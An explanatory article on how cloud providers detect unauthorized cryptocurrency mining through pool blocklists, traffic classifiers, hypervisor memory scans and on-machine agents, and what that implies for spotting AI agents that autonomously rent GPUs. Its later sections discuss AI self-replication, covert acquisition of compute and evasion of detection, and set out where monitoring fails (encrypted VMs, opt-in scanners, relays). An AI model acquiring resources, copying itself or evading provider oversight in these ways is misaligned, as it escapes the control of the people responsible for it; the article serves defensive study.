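# How cloud providers detect unauthorized cryptocurrency mining, and what that implies for spotting AI agents that quietly rent GPUs

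## How unauthorized cloud mining works, and why it is compared with a hidden AI agent

Cryptojacking is the mining of cryptocurrency on computers whose owner or payer has not agreed to it. In the cloud, where companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power by the second or the hour, a cryptojacker runs mining software on rented machines and leaves the bill to another customer or to the provider. Providers have looked for such miners for more than a decade, in billing records, in network traffic and on the machines. People who study the risks of advanced AI have more recently asked a seemingly similar question: would a provider notice an AI agent that rents graphics processors (GPUs) by itself, keeps them busy and gives nobody cause to complain? Providers have enough experience with miners to reason from, though miners and such agents differ in an important way over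 payment.

### Mining, and the parts of a cloud

Bitcoin, Monero and many other currencies keep a shared ledger without a central bookkeeper. Whoever first solves a puzzle known as proof of work gets to add the next block of transactions and collect newly issued coins. A miner combines the proposed block's data with an arbitrary number and runs them through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. If the result falls below a target, the miner has solved the puzzle. Otherwise the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again, as many times per second as the hardware allows.

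No one knows a faster way to find a hash below the target than repeated guessing. If the hash function can return N different values and T of them lie below the target, each attempt succeeds with probability T/N, and a miner needs N/T attempts on average. Long-run income is therefore proportional to the hash rate, the number of attempts per second. When more machines join, the currency's software lowers T to keep blocks arriving at the same pace, which is one every two minutes for Monero, the coin cryptojackers tend to prefer.

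A miner working alone with a millionth of Monero's total hash rate would wait nearly four years, on average, for a reward. Most miners therefore join a mining pool, a server that hands out work to many machines and shares the reward among them. Each machine proves it has been working by sending the pool results that meet a much easier target than a block requires. The pool pays in proportion to these results, sending the money to a wallet address that the miner names. Someone who may lose the machines within days is far better off with small regular payments than with a remote chance of a whole block's reward.

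Cloud providers divide their physical servers into virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. The hypervisor is the provider's software that sits beneath the virtual machines and runs them. A tenant is a customer account on the shared cloud, or the set of resources that account controls. Each tenant has a quota, which limits how many processors or GPUs it can use at once, and customers usually have to ask for more. Many providers also offer free plans or trial credit to attract new customers. Build services (also called CI platforms), of which GitHub Actions is the best known, automatically run developers' code on the provider's machines, often free up to a limit. Because these services run code uploaded by strangers, miners can use them to run mining software.

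### Four ways to get the computing power

A miner can take over a customer's account. In cases Microsoft described on its security blog in July 2023, attackers logged in with a customer's credentials, created large numbers of virtual machines inside that customer's tenant, and installed mining software on them. Nearly all the accounts lacked multi-factor authentication. The investigators saw no trace of password guessing, which suggested to them that the passwords had leaked elsewhere. Some victims incurred more than $300,000 in compute fees.

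In a variant of this attack, the intruder exploits a software flaw to take over a machine that is already running, rather than the customer's account. Such intrusions have become more common, both for mining and for other purposes. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) attributes 44.5% of the intrusions counted on the company's platform in the second half of 2025 to flaws in customers' software, up from 2.9% in the first half. The share that began with weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. This variant can be harder to detect from the bill, because new machines show up there, whereas a miner on an existing machine may only use processor time the customer already pays for.

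Some miners use fraud instead, opening an account under false pretences, running machines for as long as the provider extends credit, and never paying the bill. US prosecutors alleged roughly this in their cases against Matthew Ho and Charles Parks. Freejacking is mining on free plans or trial credit, usually through many fake accounts because one account's allowance earns next to nothing. The group that security researchers named PurpleUrchin automated the sign-ups.

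And a miner could simply pay the going rate, like any other customer.

Hijacking, fraud and freejacking all cost someone money. A hijacked customer eventually sees the bill, a defrauded provider has an unpaid invoice, and a provider with a free plan sees its costs rise without matching revenue. Microsoft considers free-trial abuse easier to catch than hijacking, because a provider can watch its own trial accounts, while a hijacker uses a legitimate user's account and can pass off new machines as that user's normal business. A miner who pays gives no one a reason to complain. If paying miners were common, providers would have had to learn to find them without relying on financial losses, and their methods would apply much more directly to an AI agent that pays.

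### What mining earns and what the machines cost

Paying miners seem to be rare because they would lose money. Microsoft writes in its post that mining on cloud processors, including GPUs, is "not financially viable if one is paying for the compute used". Microsoft sells tools that detect cryptojacking, so its claim is worth checking against numbers.

The best-known estimate of what cryptojacking costs its victims comes from Sysdig, a cloud security company. Its researchers studied TeamTNT, a cryptojacking group, or quite possibly one man, active since late 2019. They recovered ten of the group's Monero wallets from samples of its malware and traced about 40 coins to them, worth about $8,100 at prices from around April 2022. They then mined on machines rented from Amazon, in many configurations, and found that the median cost of producing a coin was about $11,000. Lang (2022), in *The Real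 Cost of Cryptomining*, put the total cost to victims at more than $430,000, or $53 billed for every dollar the attacker made. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) gives the same ratio, based on the same research.

The arithmetic holds up, since dividing the victims' cost of $430,000 by the $8,100 earned gives about 53. Forty coins at $11,000 each would cost $440,000, which is close enough to suggest that the researchers multiplied the number of coins by the cost of making one instead of adding up actual bills. This makes the figure a weak measure of harm, because TeamTNT broke into servers that were already running, and some of their owners may have paid little or nothing extra. But it is the right calculation for estimating what a miner would have had to pay to rent the machines honestly. The researchers probably missed some wallets, though this matters little because extra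 coins would raise the earnings and the cost together.

Paying for cloud machines to mine Monero would lose money even if the ratio of cost to earnings were much lower. For the renter to break even with everything else as it was in 2022, Monero would have to trade at about $11,000 instead of about $200. If the price rose fivefold, the renter would still spend more than ten dollars for each dollar mined. A rise of that size would also attract other miners, so the same machine would earn fewer coins. A renter who got the machines at a tenth of the price would still spend about five dollars for each dollar mined.

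But it describes ordinary processors. Lang explains that cryptojackers mine Monero because most cloud machines have no GPU, and that mining on GPUs would be more lucrative. The attackers Microsoft watched went after GPUs when they could, mainly the Nvidia T4, V100 and A100. In February 2023 an A100 computed 175 million hashes per second on Ethereum Proof of Work, seven times the rate of a T4. (Ethereum Proof of Work is the much smaller currency that some miners continued with after Ethereum itself dropped proof of work in September 2022.) Microsoft did not convert these rates into dollars per hour, so its table cannot be compared with a rental price, and the size of the loss on a current GPU is still unknown.

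There are still good reasons to expect mining on rented cloud hardware to lose money. Anyone can mine, and the total daily reward is roughly fixed, so miners keep joining until the reward barely covers the expenses of the most efficient ones, who have cheap electricity and their own hardware, often purpose-built chips. A cloud customer pays for electricity too, plus the provider's hardware, buildings, staff and profit. Demand for AI is another reason to expect a loss. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, a short analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, notes that Bitcoin mining facilities are turning into AI data centres. Their owners already have the site and the power supply, and some evidently think AI customers will pay more for these than mining brings in. This evidence is indirect, since Bitcoin miners do not use GPUs, but it is consistent with a loss from mining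 on rented GPUs.

A provider that finds a miner on its machines can be fairly sure that whoever bears the cost did not agree to it, although a few people might mine at a loss on purpose, for instance to turn traceable money into coins that are hard to trace. The provider doesn't need to know anything about the person behind the account, because the type of computation already suggests abuse. This is true of few other workloads, and it is not true of training or running an AI model, which legitimate customers also rent GPUs to do.

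### How common mining is among compromised machines

For a while, intruders used cloud machines for mining far more often than for anything else. Google's 2021 Threat Horizons report found that 86% of a sample of compromised instances (rented virtual machines) had been used to mine cryptocurrency and 10% to scan for further victims, according to ZDNet's *Google Cloud launches agentless cryptojacking malware scanner*. The 86% figure probably overstates mining's share of all intrusions, because the sample can include only intrusions that somebody noticed, and a miner that runs a processor at full capacity is easier to notice than a spy who copies a few files.

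The 5% figure for "resources co-opting" in the H1 2026 edition can't be compared with the 86% from 2021 to show a decline in mining. The H1 2026 edition classifies 73% of incidents in the second half of 2025 as data theft, 15% as fraud or financial theft, and 5% as resources co-opting. These percentages come from cases that Google's incident responders at Mandiant handled across all the major clouds and online business services, while the 2021 figure came from compromised machines on Google's own cloud. A company is more likely to call in incident responders for stolen customer data than for a miner on a forgotten test server. Google Cloud's examples of resources co-opting also don't include mining; they describe attackers using a victim's services to host phishing pages or send fraudulent text messages.

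Attackers still hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency. After a serious flaw in React Server Components, a widely used web framework, was disclosed in late 2025, Google saw attackers install the mining program XMRig on vulnerable machines within about 48 hours. Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found attackers breaking into AI server software to install miners. CrowdStrike also described a newer theft, LLMjacking, in which the intruder uses up the victim's paid access to AI models. In one case, an attacker with control of a cloud account sent nearly 200,000 requests to language models in two minutes. Stolen computing power evidently now has uses other than mining, and some of them don't require a mining pool.

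### An AI agent that pays

Here, a paying AI agent is an AI system that acts with no responsible person directing it and pays for the computing power it rents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the fullest account of this scenario. Such an agent would earn money online, spend it on computing power and other services, and copy itself to several cloud platforms so that it would survive the loss of any one. The paper notes that people already use agents for trading and freelance work in the hope of profit. The agent could not support itself by mining, because at anything like 53 dollars of rent per dollar earned, it would be bankrupt within days. It would need work that earns more than the machines cost, and a detector built to find mining software would not detect that work.

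Parts of the market are already open to AI agents as customers. In March 2026 io.net, a company that rents out GPUs belonging to many owners, announced a service that lets agents start GPU clusters and scale them up or down without human involvement. The source is a press release, *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), which shows what the company wants to sell but is weak evidence of who buys it. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents software agents that pay for small rented servers in bitcoin and start further copies of themselves, governed only by economic settings that each copy inherits. The paper claims the first self-replicating agent to acquire infrastructure through a commercial market, but the code was run against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so it did not face a real provider's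 fraud checks.

It is less clear whether AI models could manage the whole process unaided. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a set of tasks called RepliBench, which includes buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported that the best model of early 2023 succeeded in under 5% of attempts across 11 of these tasks, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded in over 60%. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. This is a problem for providers, because renting computing power looks like ordinary customer activity. But the tasks are simplified, and the institute thought that models of that time were unlikely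 to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without being detected. It had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

Those results are more than a year old and probably understate what current models can do. The UK AI Security Institute lists no newer replication scores among its posts up to late October 2026. A review from the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), weighs two 2025 studies that point in opposite directions. It rates one as weak support for autonomous replication and the other as weak evidence against it. Neither study shows a model sustaining itself without human help through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources, evading detection and adding computing power. Other experiments test agents that spread by breaking into machines.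 They include *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) and tests by the AI company Anthropic on poorly secured household devices, described in Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate*. Like a cryptojacker, such an agent takes over other people's machines, and the owners may notice.

Unauthorized mining is compared with a hidden AI agent because both need a lot of computing power for a long time, can run without anyone at the keyboard, and gain nothing from the provider's attention. The agent's activity would be quiet compute use, meaning steady use of rented computing power that breaks no visible rule and causes no billing dispute. But a miner runs a recognizable algorithm, usually reports to a pool, and almost never pays. An agent that rents GPUs to run a language model would use much the same software as thousands of honest customers,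 and it would pay its bills.

### Where a provider can look

A provider can observe a tenant from three places. The first is its account and billing records, which show the name and payment method on the account, the account's age, its requests for more quota, the types and locations of the machines it starts, and whether the bill gets paid. The provider already has these records for every customer because it needs them to run its business.

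Network traffic shows which outside addresses a virtual machine contacts, how often, and how much data it exchanges with them. Encryption usually hides the content of the traffic but not the addresses. Microsoft treats a connection from a customer's virtual machine to any mining pool as a strong sign of compromise.

A provider can learn the most about the work in progress from the machine itself. It can measure GPU utilization, the share of time a graphics processor is doing work, or read hardware performance counters, which are registers in a chip that count low-level events such as instructions executed. Collecting these measurements, called telemetry, doesn't require reading the customer's data. The Google scanner that ZDNet described goes further by searching a virtual machine's memory for mining software. The hypervisor gathers the evidence from outside the virtual machine, so nobody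 has to install a program on it. But the scanner does read what the customer has loaded into memory, and customers must switch the service on.

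## Detecting connections to mining pools

A machine that mines for a pool has to stay in contact with it, and a provider can look for that contact without going inside the virtual machine. Providers usually check the addresses a machine contacts against a list of known pools. Researchers have also built detectors that ignore the address and look for mining patterns in packet size and timing.

### What a miner and its pool exchange

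Most pools communicate with their miners through Stratum, a protocol that carries short text messages over an ordinary internet connection. The miner starts by subscribing to the pool's supply of work and identifying itself for payment. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how these messages differ between currencies. A Bitcoin miner subscribes first, then authorizes a worker name in a second message. A Monero miner does both in a single login message that contains its wallet address. If the pool accepts the login, it replies with an identifier for the miner and a first job, which contains the hash algorithm's name, the block data to work on and the target.

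The miner then starts guessing. Whenever it finds a result that meets the pool's easy target, it submits that result, called a share, and the pool sends back a confirmation. The pool also sends a new job each time a block is added to the currency's chain, without waiting for the miner to ask. *CryingJackpot* (Gomes, Dias and Correia, 2020) explains that ordinary web requests suit mining badly because a web server can only answer what a client asks.

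Before connecting, the virtual machine usually has to look up the pool's domain name to get a numeric address. If it uses the provider's own lookup service, the provider can record the name. The provider can also see the numeric address, the port (a number that identifies which service the traffic is for), and the size and timing of every packet. On an unencrypted connection, the provider could read everything else too, including the wallet address. Most pools now offer the same encryption that protects websites, which hides the wallet, the algorithm, the jobs and the shares.

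The packet sizes that stay visible are quite distinctive. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a connection in which the pool sends a job in a 302-byte packet, the miner submits each share in 217 bytes, and the pool confirms it in 105, with small acknowledgement packets in between. The sizes vary with the currency and software, but each kind of message stays the same size within a connection. Shi and colleagues found that over half of mining packets were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with under a tenth of packets in normal traffic. Traffic volume is much less distinctive. Their Monero capture contained about 41 packets a minute, too few to stand out on a busy server.

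A miner can't earn from a pool without this exchange, and a rented machine mining without a pool would almost never earn anything. A job goes out of date when someone adds a block to the blockchain, and the pool pays only for the shares it receives. A miner that keeps its processor use low to avoid attention submits fewer shares but needs just as many new jobs. Mining connections therefore tend to be long. Xi and colleagues measured an average of 1.9 hours, while 74% of the connections their detector initially flagged lasted less than ten minutes.

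Few customers other than miners have any reason to contact a mining pool, so even a single connection is strong evidence of mining. An AI agent that rents GPUs to run a model doesn't have to keep contacting a comparable server to get paid, or at least not one whose protocol is used only for that purpose.

### Lists of known pools

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers list matching through GuardDuty, a threat-detection service that customers can switch on for their accounts. AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* describes two alerts named BitcoinTool, both high severity by default. GuardDuty raises one when a virtual machine contacts an IP address associated with cryptocurrency, which it detects using flow logs, the records of which machines exchanged traffic. It uses the log of domain lookups to raise the other when a machine looks up a domain name associated with cryptocurrency.

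It helps to have both alerts, because a pool can change its numeric address and keep its name, while a miner with the numeric address built in never looks up a name. Each alert also misses some connections. GuardDuty's alerts based on flow logs don't cover IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses. The provider's log of names doesn't include lookups that a machine sends to an outside service, though GuardDuty has separate medium-severity alerts for machines that start using an unfamiliar lookup service or start encrypting their lookups.

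AWS compiles its lists from its own research and from other security companies. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, the BitcoinTool alerts cover the pool domains that intruders used in a campaign against AWS customers starting in November 2025. The post doesn't specify whether those domains were listed before the campaign began. GuardDuty also uses a machine-learning model to estimate the reputation of unlisted domains. The estimate is based on a domain's popularity, its history, and any links to known malicious or cryptocurrency-related domains and addresses, according to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty introduces machine learning domain reputation model to expand threat detection*. A new pool on a server with no such links could still go undetected.

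Microsoft has published the ten mining domains it saw most often in recent attacks on hijacked tenants, including Nanopool, NiceHash, SupportXMR, HeroMiners and F2Pool. These are well-known public pools, and the academic researchers joined several of them to collect samples of mining traffic. So intruders with stolen cloud accounts often don't bother to hide where they are mining. A short list can also cover a large part of the market, since Shi and colleagues found that in November 2023 the ten biggest pools for each currency they examined had more than 92% of its total hash rate. That figure covers all mining, however, and people who mine on stolen machines have more reason than most to choose an obscure pool.

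Xi and colleagues provide the best evidence of how far blocklists lag behind mining pools. They ran MineShark, their traffic classifier, on a Chinese university's 10-gigabit internet link from March to December 2023, alongside commercial detection systems that shared a blocklist. MineShark found 105 pools before the commercial systems did, with an average lead of five days for unencrypted connections and 19 days for encrypted ones. The commercial systems never detected 13 of these pools, which machines on the campus kept using for a median of 26 days and, in one case, 98 days.

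The researchers also looked up the pools' addresses in VirusTotal, a service that collects threat reports from many security companies. VirusTotal had linked only 28.4% of the addresses to mining before MineShark found them. It linked another 33.3% later, but still had not linked the remaining 38.3% when the researchers submitted their paper.

Once commercial systems had blocked an address, MineShark had no live connection to analyse, so the 105 pools include only those that the blocklist had missed at first. The comparison therefore doesn't show that commercial systems always do worse than MineShark. The number of pools that the blocklist stopped straight away is unknown, so the share of mining that a good list catches is also unknown. The campus record does show that a pool missing from the list can stay missing for weeks, especially if it uses encryption, which is long enough to run up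 a large bill on a rented GPU.

### Recognizing mining by the shape of its traffic

The first flow-based detectors used records that many network operators already keep. A NetFlow or IPFIX record gives a connection's endpoints, its duration and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction, but not its content. In 2019, Zayuelas i Muñoz, Suárez-Varela and Barlet-Ros trained standard classifiers on such records in *Detecting cryptocurrency miners with NetFlow/IPFIX network measurements*. They noticed, among other traits, that a pool sends its miner more data than it receives. *Detection of illicit cryptomining using network metadata* later reconstructed the Stratum exchange from raw NetFlow records.

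CryingJackpot, a system by Gomes and colleagues, is designed to detect mining without learning from examples of it. It describes each computer by 37 features of its traffic and 61 measurements taken inside Windows, such as processor time and memory use. Three algorithms then group computers that behave similarly, and the system flags any computer that at least two of them leave in a cluster of its own. Several of the traffic features concern servers that only one computer on the network has contacted, on the theory that a mining pool is often such a server. Adding these features improved the results a great deal.

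To test CryingJackpot, the researchers recorded nine ordinary office computers for a day, and another ten running mining scripts or mining malware. They then copied the recordings with random variations to simulate networks of 300 to 400 machines, with one victim on each of ten days. They scored the system by F1, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of miners found: F1 = 2PR/(P + R). CryingJackpot reached 97% when it used both network traffic features and Windows measurements from inside the machines. The Windows measurements contributed most of that. Adding them to the traffic features raised the best score by 39%, while adding traffic features to the Windows measurements raised it by 4.5%. On a public dataset that contained only traffic, the best of the three algorithms averaged 0.68, and the average recall across all three was 0.84.

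Even the 97% is probably too high, because an infected machine stands out more in a network of lightly altered copies than in a real network, which is less uniform. The method would also work poorly in a cloud. Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that it misses several machines infected at once, because they end up in the same cluster, and a cloud intruder typically starts many identical machines at the same time.

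Later detectors examined individual packets instead of summaries, and their reported results were much better. Feng, Li and Sisodia (2022) used the intervals between packets in *CJ-Sniffer* and claimed over 99% accuracy. Xi and colleagues then compared MineShark with CJ-Sniffer and three other published detectors (MineHunter, IoT-Light and Crypto-Aegis) on the same recordings. They used 75 ordinary mining connections with about 850 hours of traffic, on hardware ranging from a Raspberry Pi to GPU servers. In a second test, they added mining traffic that had passed through tools for disguising it, which none of the detectors had seen in training.

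| Detector | Ordinary mining found | Harmless traffic flagged | Disguised mining found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJ-Sniffer | 84.4% | 2.4% | 14.8% |
| MineHunter | 76.5% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| IoT-Light | 98.9% | 3.2% | 89.7% |
| Crypto-Aegis | 87.9% | 0.7% | 67.0% |
| MineShark | 94.8% | 0.3% | 97.3% |

IoT-Light's result in the last column means little, because the detector also flagged 85% of the harmless traffic in that test. The rivals' numbers deserve some caution, since the people who ran the comparison built the winning detector and had to choose settings for the others. But the drop from the over 99% claimed for CJ-Sniffer is large, and Xi and colleagues give a plausible reason for it. The intervals between packets vary widely with machine speed and choice of pool, so a detector that relies on them may recognize only the set-ups it has learned.

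MineShark relies more on the order of packets. It arranges a series of packets in a grid of four rows, two for the sizes of incoming and outgoing packets and two for the delays between them. A type of neural network used for image recognition then searches the grid for repetition. Whatever the currency, the pool sends a job, the miner answers with shares, and the pool confirms each share. Disguising the traffic changes some packet sizes and positions but leaves much of this repetition. In tests with heavier manipulation, of kinds absent from its training data, MineShark still detected 90.5% of the mining.

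### False alarms, and asking the pool directly

Because mining is so rare in real traffic, even these small false-positive rates would swamp an operator with false alarms. On the campus link, MineShark had to classify about 10,000 blocks of fifty packets every second. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless block in a thousand, it would raise ten false alarms a second, or more than 800,000 a day. In practice, the model produced on the order of 100,000 false alarms a day, and nobody could investigate even a small part of them by hand.

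Shi and colleagues had the same difficulty with CryptoCatch, which classifies encrypted traffic in groups of ten packets. It scored an F1 of 0.99 on a test set with roughly equal amounts of mining and normal traffic. They then captured six hours of encrypted traffic on a campus network, in which 150 of 28,074 connections were mining. At its more sensitive setting, the classifier found 132 of the 150 but wrongly flagged 3.85% of the other connections, or about 1,075, so only about one alarm in nine was correct. At the other setting, it found 130 and raised fewer false alarms.

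CryptoCatch and MineShark both reduce false alarms by contacting the suspected server. The detector poses as a miner and sends a Stratum subscription or login. A pool replies with a job, or at least with an error message in Stratum's format, whereas a video or file server can't process the request. In CryptoCatch's campus test, probing removed every false alarm, but it could not recover the 18 miners that the classifier had missed. MineShark first discards servers if most connections to them resemble mining only briefly, which cuts false alarms from on the order of 100,000 a day to on the order of 100. It then ranks the remaining servers and probes at most about a hundred addresses a day.

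This makes the combined method far more useful to a provider than the classifier alone. The provider can act on a reply from a pool with much more confidence than on a statistical resemblance, and it can add the address to its list. But the evidence comes from campuses and laboratories. MineShark needed the size and timing of individual packets, as well as five processor cores and a GPU to keep up with a single 10-gigabit link. A large cloud has far more traffic than that, and matching addresses against a list takes much less computation.

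### Private pools, relays and customers who use blockchains

Some miners connect to a relay, a server that passes messages between them and a public pool. The provider then sees only the relay's address, which may belong to an ordinary rented server that isn't on any list. A private pool, open only to its owner's machines, causes the same problem. Classifiers work better than lists here, because the miner still exchanges jobs and shares with the relay or private pool. However, the disguised traffic that Xi and colleagues recorded contained only mining, which is an easier case than a provider would often face.

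Probing can expose many of these servers too. Shi and colleagues probed 149 pool addresses (124 public, 16 relays and 9 private), and 147 responded. The other two served miners running in web browsers and respond only to registered users. However, the researchers had set up the private pools themselves and had not changed the access settings. An operator who restricts connections could leave a probe unanswered, and the provider would again have only a statistical resemblance as evidence.

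GuardDuty's BitcoinTool alerts respond to cryptocurrency-related activity in general, so a company with a legitimate reason to manage digital wallets or take part in a blockchain network can set them off without mining anything. AWS advises such customers to create a suppression rule that specifies the alert type and the machine. This is sensible, but if an intruder later installs a miner on that machine, the rule will also hide the resulting alert.

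A classifier that correctly identifies mining still can't determine whether it was authorized. Shi and colleagues note that on a campus their system cannot distinguish a researcher studying mining from someone mining to exploit the free electricity. A cloud provider is in a better position, since hardly anyone would knowingly pay cloud prices to mine. GuardDuty reports to the customer, which works when an intruder has hijacked an honest customer's account. But someone who opened the account to mine has no reason to turn GuardDuty on, so the provider can only find that person by checking its own traffic records.

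## Scanning virtual machines' memory for mining software

A relay can hide a mining pool, but the mining program must still be in the rented machine's memory while it runs. Google searches for it there with Virtual Machine Threat Detection, the scanner that ZDNet described. In the launch announcement, *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, Peacock explains that Google built the scanner into the hypervisor, where an intruder who controls a virtual machine can't easily tamper with it.

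### How the scan works

Because the hypervisor gives each virtual machine part of the physical server's memory, it can read that part without help from the virtual machine's operating system. Google Cloud scans a virtual machine as soon as someone creates it and every 30 minutes after that. The machine keeps running during the scan, loses no processor time and doesn't need a network connection.

Google looks for known mining programs by comparing hashes, in a test it calls CRYPTOMINING_HASH. An operating system divides memory into blocks called pages, typically four kilobytes each. If two machines run the same version of a program, many of its code pages are identical on both. Identical pages have the same hash and different pages almost always have different hashes, so Google can compare a machine's pages with those of known miners without storing whole programs. A sample alert in Google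 Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* identifies version 6.12.2 of XMRig for 64-bit Linux and gives the percentage of pages that matched. That percentage suggests Google can recognize a program from a partial match, although a new version may share too few pages with the old one to be recognized.

Another test, CRYPTOMINING_YARA, looks for patterns that many versions of a program share. YARA is a language that security researchers use to describe such patterns, which can be as simple as a series of bytes that must appear together. Google gives the example of proof-of-work constants, the fixed numbers that a mining algorithm uses to scramble data. Every program that mines a given currency has to use the same constants, because the network would reject results computed with any others. A rule that matches these constants can therefore detect mining software that Google has never seen.

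Google has published the names of ten such rules. Five are for particular programs, including XMRig, and one is for Monero mining software in general. The other four are for algorithms: two for Scrypt, one for CryptoNight and one for software that combines Blake2 with AES. In one sample alert, a single copy of XMRig matches four rules as well as the hash list.

The scanner also uses the names of running applications, each process's CPU use, the processor's hardware performance counters and information about the machine code that has run. Google doesn't explain how it weighs these signals against the memory tests, but its generic alert for signs of an unknown miner may depend more on these signals.

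After finding a match in memory, Google still has to work out which process is mining. The hypervisor reads memory from outside the virtual machine as pages of data, and linking those pages to a process requires interpreting the records kept by the kernel, the core of the operating system. Google Cloud's *Execution*, a guide to responding to these alerts, explains that the scanner recognizes kernels from the major Linux distributions. If the customer has built a custom kernel, the alert identifies the machine but not the process.

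Google leaves it to the customer to stop the miner. Its guide recommends contacting the machine's owner and confirming that the program is a miner before ending the process and deleting the file. Alerts stay open until the customer closes them, because the scanner can't distinguish a miner that has gone from one that has changed to avoid detection.

### GPU memory

The scanner probably doesn't read GPU memory, the separate memory on the graphics card. Google's documentation doesn't mention GPU memory or list any GPU measurements among the scanner's inputs, although The Record's *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability* reported at launch that the service looks for signs of increased "CPU or GPU usage".

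This matters less for mining than it might seem, because a GPU can't mine on its own. An ordinary program on the CPU has to load the mining code onto the card, collect jobs from the pool and send back shares. The scanner can find that program in main memory. Google's hash list includes many GPU mining programs, such as ccminer, Claymore's miner and Team Red Miner.

An AI model running on a GPU also needs a controlling program in main memory, so a similar scanner could probably recognize common AI software. It would have trouble identifying the model, because the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) usually stay on the GPU once loaded. The model's input and output text does pass through main memory, but reading this customer data would be far more intrusive than searching for a mining algorithm's constants.

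### Machines the scanner can't examine

Google's scanner can't examine the memory of Confidential VMs. The processor encrypts their data before writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. The hypervisor could still copy the pages, but they would be encrypted, so their hashes would match nothing on Google's list and the proof-of-work constants would not appear.

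Better rules wouldn't solve this problem, because customers choose encrypted memory so that they don't have to trust the provider with their data. A scanner that could read it would defeat that purpose. Peacock promises, as a reassurance, that Google never processes memory from Confidential machines. A provider that suspects such a machine of mining has to rely on evidence from outside its memory, such as network traffic and billing records. It can't treat encryption itself as suspicious, because hospitals and banks have good reasons to want it.

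The scanner doesn't support Arm processors, an alternative to the Intel and AMD chips in most servers, and has limited coverage of miners that run on Windows. These gaps look easier to close, since a hypervisor can also read the memory of machines that use Arm chips or run Windows. Google also can't scan memory in other companies' clouds, because the scanner depends on Google's hypervisor.

A more important limit for catching dishonest tenants is that customers choose whether to use the scanner, and, as with GuardDuty, someone who opened an account to mine has no reason to use it. Google offers it only on the higher tiers of Security Command Center, its security service. During the preview, customers had to switch it on themselves. Google now switches it on by default for those who have joined the Premium tier since 15 July 2022, but they can switch it off for a single project or their whole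 organization.

Google could presumably scan many more virtual machines than it does, because the same hypervisor runs under all of its customers' machines. The head of Google Cloud's security business told VentureBeat that the technology came from defences for Google's own systems (*Google Cloud adds VM threat detection to counter crypto mining attacks*). So except on machines with encrypted memory or unsupported processors, the main obstacle to scanning every tenant is probably permission to read customers' memory rather than engineering.

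### Security agents inside the machine

AWS can detect mining software from inside the machine with Runtime Monitoring, an optional GuardDuty feature that relies on a security agent (a small monitoring program, not an AI agent). AWS's *How it works* explains that the security agent records when processes start, which files they open and which network connections they make, and sends these records to GuardDuty for analysis. If a process runs a file associated with mining, GuardDuty raises a high-severity alert called CryptoMinerExecuted. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types*, the alert also includes the process's lineage (the processes that led to it), which can help an investigator work out how the miner got there.

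The security agent records events as they happen, so it can detect a miner sooner than a scan that runs every 30 minutes. In the campaign against AWS customers that began in November 2025, miners were running within ten minutes of the intruder getting in. A scan run when a machine is created could miss a miner that hasn't been downloaded yet, and the next scan would be 30 minutes later. That delay matters little if the miner runs for weeks, but it could matter if the miner stops after a few minutes.

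A security agent has to be installed, though, and it runs on the same machine as whatever it is watching. GuardDuty deploys it only when the customer turns on Runtime Monitoring. AWS's *Deploying the security agent to Amazon EC2* explains that customers can let GuardDuty manage installation across their whole account and exempt individual machines with a tag. AWS advises them to restrict who can change that tag. It also warns that an attacker may control some information in the records, such as file paths. Google's scanner needs no installation and is harder to deceive from inside the machine, but a customer can switch it off too.

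In principle, a security agent can work on machines where Google's scanner can't, because it runs on the machine's own operating system, where programs see their data decrypted. Arm chips don't have to be an obstacle either. AWS's *Prerequisites for Amazon EKS cluster support* lists the company's newer Arm processors among those its security agent supports on EKS, a service for running groups of containers (packaged applications). But when memory is encrypted, the provider needs the customer's cooperation, which a dishonest customer can refuse.

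### What Google refunds if it misses a miner

Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* lets customers on the Premium or Enterprise tier claim credits for the cost of virtual machines used in a mining attack if Google fails to warn them about it. The credits are capped at $1 million in any 12 months. By comparison, some victims in Microsoft's cases incurred more than $300,000 in fees. If Google detects the attack late, the customer can claim only the costs incurred before the warning.

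The offer covers only machine types that the scanner supports, and it excludes Confidential VMs and Windows machines, which the scanner can't examine well. It also excludes Google's Kubernetes service, which runs containers, and several services that run customers' code without giving them a virtual machine to manage. These exclusions matter because miners use such services too. In the 2025 campaign against AWS customers, the intruder mined in containers as well as on virtual machines, sometimes creating more than 50 container clusters in a single attack.

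To qualify, customers must follow Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices*. They must enable the memory scanner and the log-analysis service Event Threat Detection on all their projects. They must also name a security contact and monitor that contact's inbox. Google points out that attackers often start mining at night, at weekends or on holidays, when fewer people are watching.

Customers have to file a claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, even if they discover it later. Someone who learns of a miner from a monthly bill may have only a few days left, and a customer who doesn't notice one for two months gets no refund. The customer must show that an attack took place and help Google collect evidence, such as a copy of the mining program. Google pays in credits that expire after a year, and it can end the program with 30 days' notice.

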